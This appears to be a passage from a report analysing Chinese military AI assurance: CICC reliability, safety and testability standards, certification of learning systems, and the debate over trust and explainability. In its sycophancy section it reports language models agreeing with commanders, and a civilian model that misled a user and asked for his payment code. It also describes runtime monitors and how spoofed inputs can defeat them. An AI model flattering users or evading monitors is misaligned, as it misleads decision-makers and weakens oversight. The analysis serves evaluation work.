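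*Safety assessment for airborne CNN classifier based on conditional Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, by Ma, Bai and colleagues (2024) of the Civil Aviation University and the airliner maker COMAC, applies learning theory to an image classifier. A PAC-Bayes bound limits a network's true error rate by using its error on the training data and how much it had to learn from them. A common form, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is:

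true error ≤ measured error + √[(KL + ln(2√*n*/δ)) / 2*n*]

Here *n* is the number of pictures, and KL measures how far training moved the weights from a guess the developers made beforehand. Strictly, the bound applies to a network with slightly randomised weights. Suppose the measured error is 2% on 10,000 pictures, KL is 100 and δ is 0.05. The true error is then at most 9.4%. If KL is 5,000, the bound rises to 52%, which is too high to be useful.

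The method appeals to military developers because they don't have to hold back scarce pictures for testing. But if they can spare 10,000 independent pictures, an ordinary test with 2% errors gives a much tighter upper limit on the error rate, about 2.2%. Neither method accounts for an enemy who changes how vehicles look.

A more radical idea, which Dong Lei and colleagues trace to a 2015 NASA report, is to license software as regulators license pilots. The software might need hundreds of thousands of simulated flying hours and thousands of real ones. This would emphasize performance over paperwork, but thousands of real hours are too few to show that the most dangerous functions are safe. Three thousand one-hour flights without a catastrophe rule out only catastrophe rates above about one per 1,000 hours, while the target for civil airliners is less than one per billion hours. Examiners can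 pass a human pilot after far fewer hours because they have long experience of how people learn and what mistakes they make.

Western engineers are working on the same problem. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, identifies several aspects of machine learning that are incompatible with existing standards. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus Defence and Space, examines how far civil learning assurance suits military products.

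### Fixed weights or continuing learning

All these methods are easier to apply if the weights stay fixed after approval. Dong Lei and colleagues object that even then, each activation of a neuron alters the approved configuration. This seems mistaken, because activations are temporary results, like the fuel reading in the alarm program, and a checksum can prove that the weights haven't changed. The objection does apply to a network that keeps learning in flight.

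Their survey of possible aviation uses lists ten functions for which certification would be mandatory. Seven learn only before flight, and certifiers had at least some relevant experience with four of these. The other three, including an adaptive flight controller, learn during flight, and certifiers had no experience with any of them. Dong Lei and colleagues also reported in 2023 that no AI-based avionics system of either kind had yet passed airworthiness certification.

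Configuration control would also break down. If 20 drones each flew twice a day and adjusted their weights after every flight, they would produce 1,200 new versions in a month. No board could review them all, and after the first day no two drones would run the same version. A ban on learning in service would solve this and fit China's diplomatic objection to weapons that evolve beyond human expectations.

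The argument for letting a system keep learning is that the enemy changes too. If an enemy repaints its vehicles every week and a new network takes three months to approve, the network will always be out of date by the time it is approved. In *Exploration of the Development Trend of Software Support in Intelligent Weapon Systems*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) see weaknesses in how current software support adapts to the battlefield. They expect computing power near the front to provide real-time support, and AI to do some of the support work on its own.

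One compromise is to let the drones collect data but have the maker retrain one network, test it and install the same version on every drone. The PLA could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance which data the maker may add, which tests the new network must pass and how many cases it may get wrong that the old one got right. Part of the test set would have to stay secret from the maker.

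## New standards for the reliability, safety and testability of intelligent systems

Developers who document a neural network under the public GJB software standards have to adapt rules meant for ordinary code. In 2025 CICC issued voluntary standards that deal with learned components directly. They apply to "complex intelligent systems", which CICC defines as systems that perceive, reason, decide and act in uncertain, open surroundings using methods such as machine learning. Reconnaissance drones and driverless taxis both fit this definition.

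T/CICC 35001, a list of terms for a theory called belief reliability, came out in June. T/CICC 35012 on reliability and T/CICC 35013 on environmental adaptability followed in September. T/CICC 35018 on functional safety, T/CICC 35019 on testability and T/CICC 35020 on maintainability appeared in November.

Beihang University is listed first among the drafters of all five standards from September and November. A software evaluation centre of Norinco, the state ordnance group, helped write the ones on reliability, safety and testability, as did institutes of the state shipbuilding and electronics groups. The Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute worked on maintainability. Some other drafters have no obvious link to Chinese weapons, such as the University of Warwick in Britain, which worked on the reliability standard.

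| Standard | Subject | Military standards among its normative references |
|---|---|---|
| T/CICC 35001 | Belief reliability terms | GJB 451B |
| T/CICC 35012 | Reliability | None |
| T/CICC 35013 | Environmental adaptability | GJB 451B, GJB 8892.14 and GJB 8892.15 |
| T/CICC 35018 | Functional safety | None |
| T/CICC 35019 | Testability | None |
| T/CICC 35020 | Maintainability | GJB 451A, GJB 2072 and GJB 3872A |

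The safety and testability standards list only civil documents as normative references, which are the documents a user needs to apply a standard. The safety standard's bibliography also lists GJB/Z 102, a military guide to software design. Many clauses use the word "shall", but they bind only an organisation that adopts the standard or signs a contract that cites it.

### Reliability of the data, the model and the platform

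T/CICC 35012 defines reliability as keeping performance within acceptable limits when the data drift, an adversary interferes or a component fails. The standard requires training sets to include samples with environmental interference, some with several kinds at once, and developers must record these samples' share of the set. In service, the system must detect disturbed inputs and filter or correct them.

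The standard also includes a measure of overlap between training and test data, which is the number of shared samples divided by the size of the smaller set. If 50 of 1,000 test pictures also appear among 20,000 training pictures, the overlap is 5%. The measure doesn't count near-identical frames from the same flight as shared, but according to a note in the definitions, developers should separate such data by time or subject.

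Developers must test the model with cross-validation or something equivalent. In cross-validation, they train the network several times, hold back a different part of the data each time, and check whether the results are stable. Critical tasks need redundant models, preferably of different kinds. If two networks each miss 5% of tanks and their errors are independent, both will miss the same tank only 0.25% of the time. But networks trained on the same pictures probably miss some of the same tanks. If the second network misses half of the tanks that the first one misses, the figure rises to 2.5%, ten times as high.

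The platform is the hardware and software that run the model. It must detect faults, stop programs from using up memory or processor time, and keep core functions running when an outside service fails.

The standard's measures include the probability of failure on demand, which is the number of failed requests divided by all requests. CICC suggests it for transactions and batch jobs, but it also suits a function that a weapon needs only occasionally, such as an emergency stop. If a stop command fails twice in 400 trials, the figure is 0.5%. The same rate would be much worse for a recogniser that handles 200 targets per sortie, which would have a 63% chance of at least one error on each sortie. The standard sets no target value or minimum number of trials, so a maker could report 0% after ten successful trials.

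Developers must also record each model's version, training data and settings, and keep at least one stable version in reserve. Rolling back to an earlier version is quick and returns the system to behaviour that testers have already examined. It can also bring back an old weakness, for example if the developers had retrained a recogniser because the enemy had learned to fool it.

T/CICC 35001 is more theoretical. It defines belief reliability as a system's ability to keep its performance margin above zero, where the margin is the gap between the system's performance and the user's requirement. A recogniser that must identify a tank at 2 kilometres and can do so at 2.4 has a margin of 400 metres. The theory separates randomness in the system from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. This distinction is useful for a weapon, which may face both fog that varies from day to day and new enemy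 camouflage that is unknown until someone photographs it.

Other parts of the theory suit neural networks less well. The theory relies on an equation that links performance to properties such as size, material, temperature and load, and nobody has such an equation for a tank recogniser. It also assumes that margins shrink over time, but a network's weights don't wear out. Its margin shrinks when the enemy's vehicles change, and retraining may restore it.

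### Low confidence and unfamiliar inputs

A model that meets T/CICC 35012 outputs a confidence level, and its developers decide beforehand what happens when confidence is low. The options are an automatic recheck, human intervention or a conservative decision. All three are harder in combat. There may be no time for a recheck, and jamming can cut off the operator. It also isn't always clear which decision is conservative. An attack drone can hold fire, but a ship may be lost if its defensive gun does the same because the software identifies an approaching object as a missile with only 60% confidence.

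A confidence threshold is only useful if the confidence figures are accurate. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. T/CICC 35018 measures the departure from this ideal with the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate:

ECE = Σ (|*B*_m| / *n*) × |acc(*B*_m) − conf(*B*_m)|

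Here *n* is the number of answers, |*B*_m| is the number in group *m*, acc(*B*_m) is the share of those answers that are correct, and conf(*B*_m) is their average confidence.

Suppose a recogniser gives 100 answers. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.90, and 51 of those (85%) are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.60, and only 16 (40%) are right. The ECE is:

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11

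The recogniser is overconfident by 11 percentage points on average, but by 20 points on doubtful answers, where an operator most needs an accurate confidence estimate.

Overconfidence in some conditions can also cancel out underconfidence in others. For example, if half of the answers with 80% confidence come from daytime and half from night, and 95% of the daytime answers and 65% of the night-time ones are right, then 80% are right overall. Their ECE is zero, even though operators would trust the recogniser far too much at night. The calibration test in T/CICC 35012 would expose this problem because it also checks subgroups separately. A recogniser can also have an ECE of zero and still perform poorly, for example if it is always 50% confident and right half the time.

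Calibration on a test range may not hold for inputs unlike the test data, so T/CICC 35018 also uses AUROC to measure how well a system detects unfamiliar inputs. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher strangeness score than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If 10 of every 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones will raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. A crew that sees 11 false alarms for every correct one may start to ignore the alarms.

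The result also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the testers choose. Under the safety standard, these should be varied and clearly different from the system's normal inputs. The clear difference makes the test easier, because almost any detector can tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a tank. A tank under a new kind of netting would be a harder and more realistic test.

For systems in service, the same standard measures drift as the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the training data and the incoming data. If 20% of the training pictures but 65% of those from a new front are darker than a certain level, the gap is at least 0.45. Calculating it doesn't require knowing what the pictures show. Calculating the standard's performance decay index does, because the index is based on accuracy. If accuracy falls from 95% before deployment to 76% in service, the index is 0.20.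 An army may not find out for weeks whether a burning vehicle was a missile launcher, so it often couldn't calculate the index in time to act on it.

### Hazard analysis

Functional safety means that the safety-related parts of a system work as intended, so that failures don't cause unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment. Under T/CICC 35018, analysts begin with a hazard analysis. They list what could go wrong and rate each hazard by severity, exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises) and controllability (whether someone can still prevent the harm). They then assign a safety integrity level and write safety goals for the unacceptable risks.

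If a driverless supply lorry fails to detect a soldier kneeling on a track, for example, the severity is high. Exposure is high inside a camp and low on an empty road, and controllability is low if it is dark and the soldier is facing away. The safety goal might be that the lorry stops for any person in its path. The standard has no table for turning the three ratings into an integrity level, so two teams could agree on every rating and still choose different levels.

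The three ratings come from car safety, and the bibliography lists the international car standard ISO 26262 and its Chinese counterpart. The ratings work well enough for a lorry but are harder to apply to a weapon that might mistake a bus for a missile launcher. People on the bus can do nothing to prevent the harm, and exposure depends partly on the enemy, who may deliberately park launchers among buses.

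The standard's hardware measures are also used for cars. One covers latent faults, such as a dead backup sensor, which go unnoticed until a second fault makes them dangerous. Another is the probability per hour of a dangerous hardware failure. A military buyer should want both figures, but neither covers errors that a neural network makes on working hardware, such as missing every lorry in snow.

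### A simple monitor and a human driver

The most practical safeguard in T/CICC 35018 is a runtime monitor, a small program that runs beside the AI and checks its outputs against fixed limits. If an output breaks a limit, the monitor overrides the AI and switches to a cautious backup action. The monitor should be simple enough for engineers to prove that it works, and it should share as few resources and causes of failure with the AI as possible.

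For a search drone, the monitor might compare each planned position with the boundary of the permitted area. If the AI plans a route across the boundary, the monitor rejects it and makes the drone circle. Engineers can verify a comparison of a few coordinates far more easily than a neural network with millions of weights. But if the monitor and the AI get the drone's position from the same satellite receiver, a false signal will give both the wrong position, and the drone may cross the boundary without triggering the monitor.

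A monitor like this can also check whether a target is inside the permitted area, but not whether it is a bus. Identifying the target would take a second recogniser, which would be about as hard to verify as the first. Monitors are therefore much better at limiting where and when a weapon acts than at checking what it attacks.

The backup action also has to take effect quickly. The safety standard lists "time to safe state" among its abbreviations but never uses it as a measure. It does measure how many times the system breaks its limits per hour or per kilometre. A low rate could mean that the AI behaves well or that the limits are too loose.

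For systems that rely on a person as backup, the standard measures takeover time:

takeover time = time of the first stable, effective human control − time of the system's request

The definition refers to a "driver". At 200 km/h, a drone covers about 280 metres during a five-second takeover. Testers should report the slowest takeovers as well as the average, because one operator who takes 20 seconds could lose the aircraft.

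A driver controls one car, but a drone operator may supervise ten aircraft. If a jammer makes all ten need help at once and each takes ten seconds, the operator will not get to the last one for 90 seconds. A takeover time measured with one drone would not include this delay. Takeover time also does not measure the quality of the decision, so an operator who quickly approves the wrong target gets a good score.

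### A safety case that stays current

T/CICC 35018 defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a stated environment. It calls the safety case the core document for showing a regulator or certifier that a system is safe. Monitors, calibration tests and hazard analyses can supply evidence for it.

A drone's safety case might include the claim that the drone will not attack outside its assigned area. The evidence could be a proof that the monitor's program is correct, flight tests of navigation error, and tests with false satellite signals. Setting out the claim with its evidence makes gaps visible. If the false signals in the tests shifted the drone's position by at most 100 metres, the argument doesn't cover an enemy who can shift it by a kilometre.

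The standard requires developers to keep the safety case up to date during service by adding new operating data, accident reports and unexpected events. Every software or model update also needs an analysis of its effects and a full set of regression tests. This would improve on a safety case that is left unchanged after approval, and it would suit the PLA's in-service assessment. However, the standard doesn't assign anyone to review the new evidence or specify when problems with the safety argument should ground the drones, so a maker could record that its main safety claim had failed while the drones kept flying.

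### How easy a system is to test

Testability is how effectively, fully and repeatably testers can examine a system with the resources they have. It matters a great deal for learned components because testers can't diagnose a failure if the system doesn't record its network's inputs and outputs. T/CICC 35019 divides testability into nine dimensions.

| Dimension | What testers can do | Example of a measure |
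|---|---|---|
| Observability | See the system's internal state and behaviour | Planned indicators that are in place |
| Controllability | Set inputs, parameters, random seeds and faults | Components with controlled random seeds |
| Decomposability | Test parts separately | Stages with their own test scripts |
| Isolability | Keep tests apart from live operation and contain faults | Faults successfully contained |
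| Reproducibility | Get the same results within a statistical tolerance | Software dependencies with fixed versions |
| Diagnosability | Find the cause of a failure | Faults correctly diagnosed |
| Coverability | Measure how much the tests cover | Planned key scenarios tested |
| Automatability | Run tests automatically | Test cases that run automatically |
| Data testability | Check data for errors, bias and drift | Labels that conflict |

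Testers convert the measures to a common scale and combine them into a score *S*_i for each dimension. They then calculate a testability index:

TI = Σ *W*_i × *S*_i

Experts choose the weights *W*_i, which add up to 1, and the index determines a grade.

| Grade | Index | Description |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90–1.00 | High; tests cover all key scenarios and fault types |
| B | 0.80–0.90 | Fairly high; tests cover the great majority of scenarios and fault types |
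| C | 0.70–0.80 | Meets basic requirements, with weaknesses in some dimensions |
| D | 0.60–0.70 | Low; testers can't effectively check some key risks |
| E | Below 0.60 | Seriously inadequate; can't meet the standard |

The grades can contradict their own descriptions. Suppose the nine dimensions have equal weights, and a drone scores 0.95 on eight of them but only 0.20 on coverage:

TI = (8 × 0.95 + 0.20) / 9 = 0.87

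The drone gets a B, which is supposed to mean tests cover most scenarios. It would still get a B, with a score of 0.84, if its coverage score were zero. With its original coverage score, it would drop to a C only if the experts gave coverage more than a fifth of the total weight. A minimum score would be a simple remedy, as with autonomy grades.

Several measures also give higher scores to less ambitious plans. Scenario coverage is the number of key scenarios tested divided by the number planned, so a maker who plans ten easy scenarios and runs them all gets 100%, while one who plans 200 and runs 150 gets 75%. The index also appears to use the same min–max scaling as CICC's evaluation standard for swarms, in which case scoring a drone tested alone would require dividing by zero.

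The text also has editing errors. The "probability of test data contamination" is calculated by dividing the number of times that live data stayed out of the tests by the number of tests, so if live data never got in, the contamination probability would be 100%. The clause headed "data drift monitoring" is about turning business logic into rules and doesn't mention drift, apparently because someone pasted in the wrong paragraph.

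The list of test methods is more useful than the index. One method is metamorphic testing, which is for tasks where nobody knows the right answer. Testers state how the output should change when the input changes. They may not know the safest route past five radars, but adding a sixth should never lower the risk of the safest route. If the planner's risk estimate falls, something is wrong. The standard also requires testers to set limits on how much performance may fall when developers compress a network to fit a smaller computer.

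### Harsh conditions and maintenance

T/CICC 35013 covers noise, light, power supply, electromagnetic interference, temperature, humidity and vibration, including several at once. It is closer to military practice than the safety standard is. Its references include two parts of a GJB series on setting requirements for weapons, and one of its typical uses is assigning tasks to a drone formation. Under the standard, a system that can't cope with the conditions should fall back from autonomous to semi-autonomous operation and then to manual control. This is sensible as long as the conditions that disable the autonomy, such as electromagnetic interference, don't also cut the operator's link.

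T/CICC 35020 includes measures of how long a system takes to detect drift and how quickly developers can install a new model without interrupting service. The standard calls for simulation before any change to decision-making software, and for an emergency stop and human intervention.

Its formula for rollback success needs correcting because it divides successful rollbacks by all attempted updates instead of by failed updates. A maker that attempts 100 updates and recovers from all five that fail would score 5% instead of 100%.

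### How well the standards fit weapons

Parts of the safety standard were clearly written with road traffic in mind. The typical failures it lists for planning software include breaking traffic rules and choosing an uncomfortable path. Its fairness measure requires the rates of correct detections and of false alarms to be the same across protected groups, and its example is a pedestrian detector that works less well for people with a certain skin colour or certain clothing.

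Testers could still use the fairness measure on a weapon, to check whether its recogniser mistakes civilians for fighters more often in one region or when they wear a certain kind of clothing. They would also need to limit the error rate itself, because a weapon that misidentifies every group at the same rate satisfies the formula, however high that rate is.

The standards on reliability, safety and testability cover attackers who deceive a model, poison its data or steal information, but not enemy forces or lawful targeting. They contain no test of whether a system can tell a soldier from a civilian or whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. T/CICC 35018 does require developers to identify all the laws that apply to their system. A weapons maker could include the law of armed conflict under this clause, but would have to devise the tests itself.

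Research from one of the drafting institutes is more openly military. *Task reliability evaluation method for autonomous intelligent system based on multi-agent approach* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides a mission into six stages, from searching for a target to carrying out the task. It includes success criteria for recognising targets, judging threats and choosing actions, and its simulated software issues strike commands. Yang and Liu work at a shipbuilding institute that helped to write the reliability standard, and both names appear in the standard's list of drafters. At least some of the drafters therefore probably had weapons in mind, although the standard is general. The method is a research proposal, and recognising a target correctly doesn't by itself make an attack lawful.

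None of the three main standards sets a pass mark for safety or reliability. The testability grades come closest, but they measure how easy a system is to test, so a drone graded A could still fail every test. Leaving the numbers out makes sense because the same safety standard covers chatbots and self-driving cars, and no single limit on calibration error or failure rate would suit both. The buyer therefore has to set the limits, the number of trials and the consequences of failure.

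Assessments under T/CICC 35013 are meant to provide a basis for certification, but the document doesn't name a certifying body. T/CICC 35013 and T/CICC 35020 both cite the reliability standard, which is weak evidence of adoption because the three share a lead drafter. A contract, test report or GJB standard that cited one of these documents would be much stronger evidence. Even so, a contract that cited T/CICC 35018 without adding any limits could require a maker to measure its drone's calibration error but not to keep it low.

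## Demands for trustworthy and explainable military AI

A purchaser can set limits on a system's calibration error or failure rate, but a commander still has to decide whether to act on its advice. Chinese military writers discuss this decision as a question of trust, and many link trust to explainability, a system's ability to explain its outputs in ways people can understand and check. CICC's safety standard, T/CICC 35018-2025, lists four uses for these explanations: understanding a model's behaviour, diagnosing faults, building trust and establishing responsibility after an accident.

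### What Chinese experts wrote from 2020 to 2022

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study, reviews 130 articles on military AI published in Chinese journals between 2020 and 2022. Of these, 59 discussed obstacles to developing or fielding military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. The other 11 had authors with other affiliations or none stated.

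Eight of the 20 entries in Bresnick's table of worries about trust concern explainability, compared with four for predictability and three for reliability. The entries are examples, so they don't show how many authors held each view. Xue Ying and Fang Chao, of a Tsinghua University laboratory, wrote that "military intelligence in China is still in its infancy", referring to the military use of AI. Bresnick thought this might be an overstatement.

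The articles make several complaints about testing:

- Testers can't try an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario, so they can't evaluate it fully. Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang made this point, and added that the tests themselves may be unsafe.
- Trials cost a lot.
- China lacks standards for testing AI-enabled weapons.
- It is hard to measure how intelligent a system is, and people don't trust a system whose intelligence they can't verify.

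The first complaint applies to every military. CICC's 2025 standards have since partly addressed the third, though they are voluntary. The fourth matters less than it seems, because a purchaser needs to know whether a drone can find tanks, not how intelligent it is. The paper also recommends building dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment, creating standard datasets for AI-guided missiles, and testing each component before connecting it to the others.

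Bresnick's search paired "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons", "strategic stability" or "weapon", so it would find many articles about escalation and miss many specialist papers on testing. Bresnick counted recommendations as evidence of shortcomings, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. This is reasonable, but a call for better test standards doesn't prove that none existed. Several entries in the table rest on an article by Zeng Zilin about the US Army's use of AI, so they are weak evidence of the PLA's own experience. The articles stop in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, so they offer little evidence of Chinese views of today's language models.

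### Four reasons for wanting trust

Commanders may ignore advice they don't understand. Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang, both cited by Bresnick, worried that people would not trust recommendations without an explanation. Experimental evidence from outside China gives this some support. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier 2026) quotes a study that found strong evidence that people were too reluctant to follow a military algorithm, especially when an attack risked high collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced this reluctance.

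A second reason is the harm that errors can cause. The articles in Bresnick's study warn of attacks on civilians and friendly troops, and of false alarms that start or escalate a war. Han Hongtao was concerned about nuclear command and early warning, where an unexplained alarm would be especially dangerous. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) describes a related risk for other countries, which would find it harder to understand how an AI-assisted PLA reaches its decisions. However, an explanation prevents harm only if someone has time to read it and stop the attack, while a low error rate protects civilians even if no one understands the model.

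Chinese writers also want a human to be accountable. In 2025, *PLA Daily*, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, argued that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war, according to *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026). Lim counted 45 articles in 2018 that gave the commander final authority over AI-enabled operations, and 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the claim became only slightly more common within that coverage. Lim's keyword search also covers only what the newspaper printed, which may differ from what officers believe. Defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin made a similar point about responsibility in March 2026 while criticising American use of AI.

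Good records matter more for this purpose than explanations. Investigators would need to know which version of the software was running, what the screen showed and who approved the attack. A system could log all of this even if nobody could explain its neural network.

The Party's control of its forces is the reason given least often in print. In Lim's collection, arguments about commanders and the battlefield outnumber arguments about Party control by well over 20 to one. Lim cautions that the two overlap, since in the PLA a professional argument can serve a political purpose. Party control could also favour more automation. Nouwens suggests that leaders worried about corrupt or disloyal officers might turn to AI-enabled command to bypass them. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, describes another motive, making up for the PLA's lack of combat experience.

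Lim argues that officers frightened by the recent purges of their seniors may report what their superiors want to hear, and that an AI that learns from readiness and logistics reports will then learn from false ones. *PLA Daily* mentioned data fabrication six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, but Lim found no article that connected pressure on officers to the data behind military AI. Systems that rely on cameras or sonar are much less exposed to false reports. Their test records may still be affected, because in-service assessment presumably depends partly on what units report, and a unit could make a drone look more trustworthy than it is by hiding its failures.

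### Language models that agree with the commander

Language models have become a new concern since Bresnick's articles. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA and Chinese defence firms had very likely adapted such models for intelligence work. *大模型技术的军事应用综述* (2024), by Gao, Shen and colleagues at the People's Armed Police's engineering university, reviews military uses of large models and the difficulties they raise, and lists "human in the loop" among its keywords.

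In June 2026, *PLA Daily* called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, a "severe threat", according to Liu Zhen's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. CCTV News' *如何避免AI大模型“顺着你说”？* (2026) reported a civilian case from the same month, in which a man in Hebei lost 600 yuan after following a model's advice on changing a ticket. The model agreed to compensate him, asked for his payment code and, when no money came, drafted a lawsuit against itself.

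Tian Tian, an AI safety specialist, told CCTV that people who rate a model's answers during training tend to give higher ratings to answers they like. Models rarely get clear facts wrong, but are more likely to follow the user's preference when a question is ambiguous. Much military intelligence is ambiguous. Zheng Xiaolong, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that developers using this kind of training could reduce sycophancy but probably not eliminate it. Jonathan Kwik, whose work is summarised in the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025), recommends better design, and better training for military users.

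Testers could measure sycophancy fairly easily. For example, they could write 200 intelligence cases and give each to the model twice with the same evidence, once with a note that the commander expects an attack and once with a note that the commander expects an exercise. If the model's assessment switches to match the note in 60 cases, its sycophancy rate is 30%. An accuracy test with neutral wording would not detect this, and a test in which the commander's expectation was always right would score sycophantic answers as correct.

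T/CICC 35018-2025 lists four typical failures of language models: invented facts, harmful content, malicious instructions hidden in the input and leaks of private data. Sycophancy isn't among them. The standard recommends public benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and lets another language model mark the answers, though that model may share the first one's faults. It also treats language models as producing information without directly controlling physical objects. That is true of a chatbot, but a commander could still order a strike on the basis of its answer.

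### What an explanation means in a test

A local explanation covers one decision, such as why a drone turned towards an enemy aircraft at a particular moment. In *面向智能空战有人/无人机协同可解释方法* (2026), Xiong Wei, Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Northwestern Polytechnical University, developed a way to explain the decisions of drones that fight alongside a crewed aircraft. The drones learn by trial and error, and the researchers consider the resulting tactics hard to understand and trust. Their software picks out the key decisions in a flight path, then uses Shapley values to calculate how much each input contributed to them.

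A Shapley value is an input's average contribution over every order in which the software could receive the inputs. Suppose a drone gives an attack a score that depends on two inputs:

| Inputs the software has | Attack score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Enemy's range | 0.4 |
| Enemy's radar lock | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The range adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The radar lock adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9, and a pilot would learn that range mattered slightly more.

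A network usually can't run with an input missing, so engineers calculating Shapley values have to insert a substitute, perhaps the average range in the training data. A different substitute would give different Shapley values for the same decision, and the pilot would probably never know which one the engineers chose.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, for example that the drone would have turned away if the enemy had been 5 kilometres farther off. Testers can check this by moving the simulated enemy and rerunning the same software. That makes counterfactuals easier to verify than most explanations, but they are incomplete. The drone might also have turned away with less fuel, and a pilot who sees only the first counterfactual may think fuel didn't matter.

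T/CICC 35018-2025 doesn't require a particular method. It does include a score for how consistent the explanations are:

consistency = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ *d*(*E*(*x*_i), *E*(*x*_i′)) / *d*(*x*_i, *x*_i′)

Here *x*_i is an input, *x*_i′ is a very similar one, *E* is the explanation, *d* is the distance between two items and *N* is the number of pairs. If two pictures of a tank differ by 0.10 and their explanations by 0.02, the ratio is 0.2 and the pair scores 0.8. The score is worth knowing because an explanation that changes completely when a cloud passes is useless.

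The score is hard to interpret, however. If the explanations differ by 0.30 instead, it is −2, and measuring the pictures on a different scale would change it again. A maker who reports 0.8 without giving the distance measures has told the buyer very little. The score also penalises some good explanations. When a small change, such as a white flag appearing on a vehicle, rightly alters the decision, the explanation should change a lot.

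### Consistent but false

If a program gives the same explanation for every picture, such as "I recognised the turret", the distance between any two explanations is zero. The consistency score is therefore a perfect 1, even if the network never uses the turret.

A more realistic program might colour the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered. In the earlier example, a network relies on sand to find tanks. If the program tends to colour sharp edges, it will highlight the turret in picture after picture, so similar pictures will get similar but wrong explanations.

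Testers can check whether a network relies on the background to identify a tank by changing parts of the picture. If its confidence falls only from 0.92 to 0.90 when they cover the turret, but falls to 0.30 when they replace the sand with grass, the network relied much more on the sand than on the turret. A grey square over the turret makes the picture unlike anything in the training data, though, so a fall in confidence might only mean the picture is unfamiliar. Testers should try several realistic changes, such as netting over the turret.

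T/CICC 35018-2025 partly addresses the problem by having experts check whether the model's decisions follow domain knowledge and real causes rather than accidental patterns in the data. But a tank expert would expect a good recogniser to rely on the turret, so the expert would probably accept a false explanation that highlighted the turret and reject an accurate one that highlighted the sand, although the accurate one would be far more useful. The experts should therefore also see how the model's output changes when the pictures are altered.

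Language models make this harder because they write plausible reasons. A model that agrees with a commander's guess will probably cite radio traffic or vehicle tracks rather than the guess. Testers could remove the evidence it cites and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the stated reason was probably not the real one, although the model may have had other evidence for the same conclusion.

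### Understanding, test results or supervision

Chinese authors disagree about how to make up for not knowing what a network has learned. Xiong Wei and colleagues want models that pilots can understand, and report that redesigning their model's inputs made it much easier to explain without reducing its performance. The usual objection is that understandable models perform worse. For example, a person can follow a flowchart with 20 branches, but nobody has written one that recognises tanks from pixels. Pilots also don't have time to study a chart of Shapley values during a dogfight. Explanations are probably more useful to testers, who have weeks to find out that a recogniser depends on sand in the images.

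Others put more weight on performance. Few Chinese authors argue openly for accepting a black box, but Dong Lei and colleagues discussed a similar idea for aviation, licensing software as regulators license pilots. Defenders of this approach can point out that armies trust pilots without examining how their brains work. InternetUA reported that Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, called in 2026 for AI to automate decisions in real time. Nobody could review an explanation for each of those decisions, so in practice confidence would have to come from earlier tests.

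But strong test results may not carry over to battle. *PLA Daily* has warned that narrow training data can produce systems with "high score, low ability", in Lim's translation. The American paper *Trust But Verify* uses weighted scores for factual reliability, robustness and ethics to compare language models for military decisions. These scores help a buyer choose between models, but the highest-scoring model may still fail on a question no benchmark includes.

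*PLA Daily* favors human supervision. On New Year's Eve 2024, it preferred a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to DT Next. It argued that AI works within preset limits and often lacks originality, while commanders can adapt, The Week (2025) reported. In the same journal issue as Zhu's article, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology also call for people and machines to decide together.

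Supervision works only if the supervisor can spot mistakes. In November 2026, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性*, an article in *PLA Daily*, argued that AI had hidden uncertainty at every step of command rather than removing it. If detection, identification, threat assessment, planning and damage assessment each have an independent 95% chance of being right, all five will be right only 77% of the time, yet the commander may see a single confident recommendation.

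People also stop checking a system that is usually right. If a system makes one mistake in every 500 recommendations, an operator who sees 100 recommendations in an exercise has an 82% chance of seeing no mistakes. After several such exercises, approving everything will seem sensible. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun warned in 2022 that excessive reliance on AI could cause accidental escalation, according to Bresnick. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) adds that language-model tools may weaken their users' judgement, which would make the users worse supervisors over time.

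The study that Schneier quotes found too little trust rather than too much, so excessive trust isn't inevitable. Both are errors, so a military needs calibrated trust, where people follow a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, similarly argues that armies should judge how well people and machines work together, as well as how reliable the model is.

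Testers could measure this with a trial in which operators use three different displays to accept or reject a system's recommendations. In a hypothetical example, the system gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. For simplicity, suppose that rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision and rejecting a right one never does.

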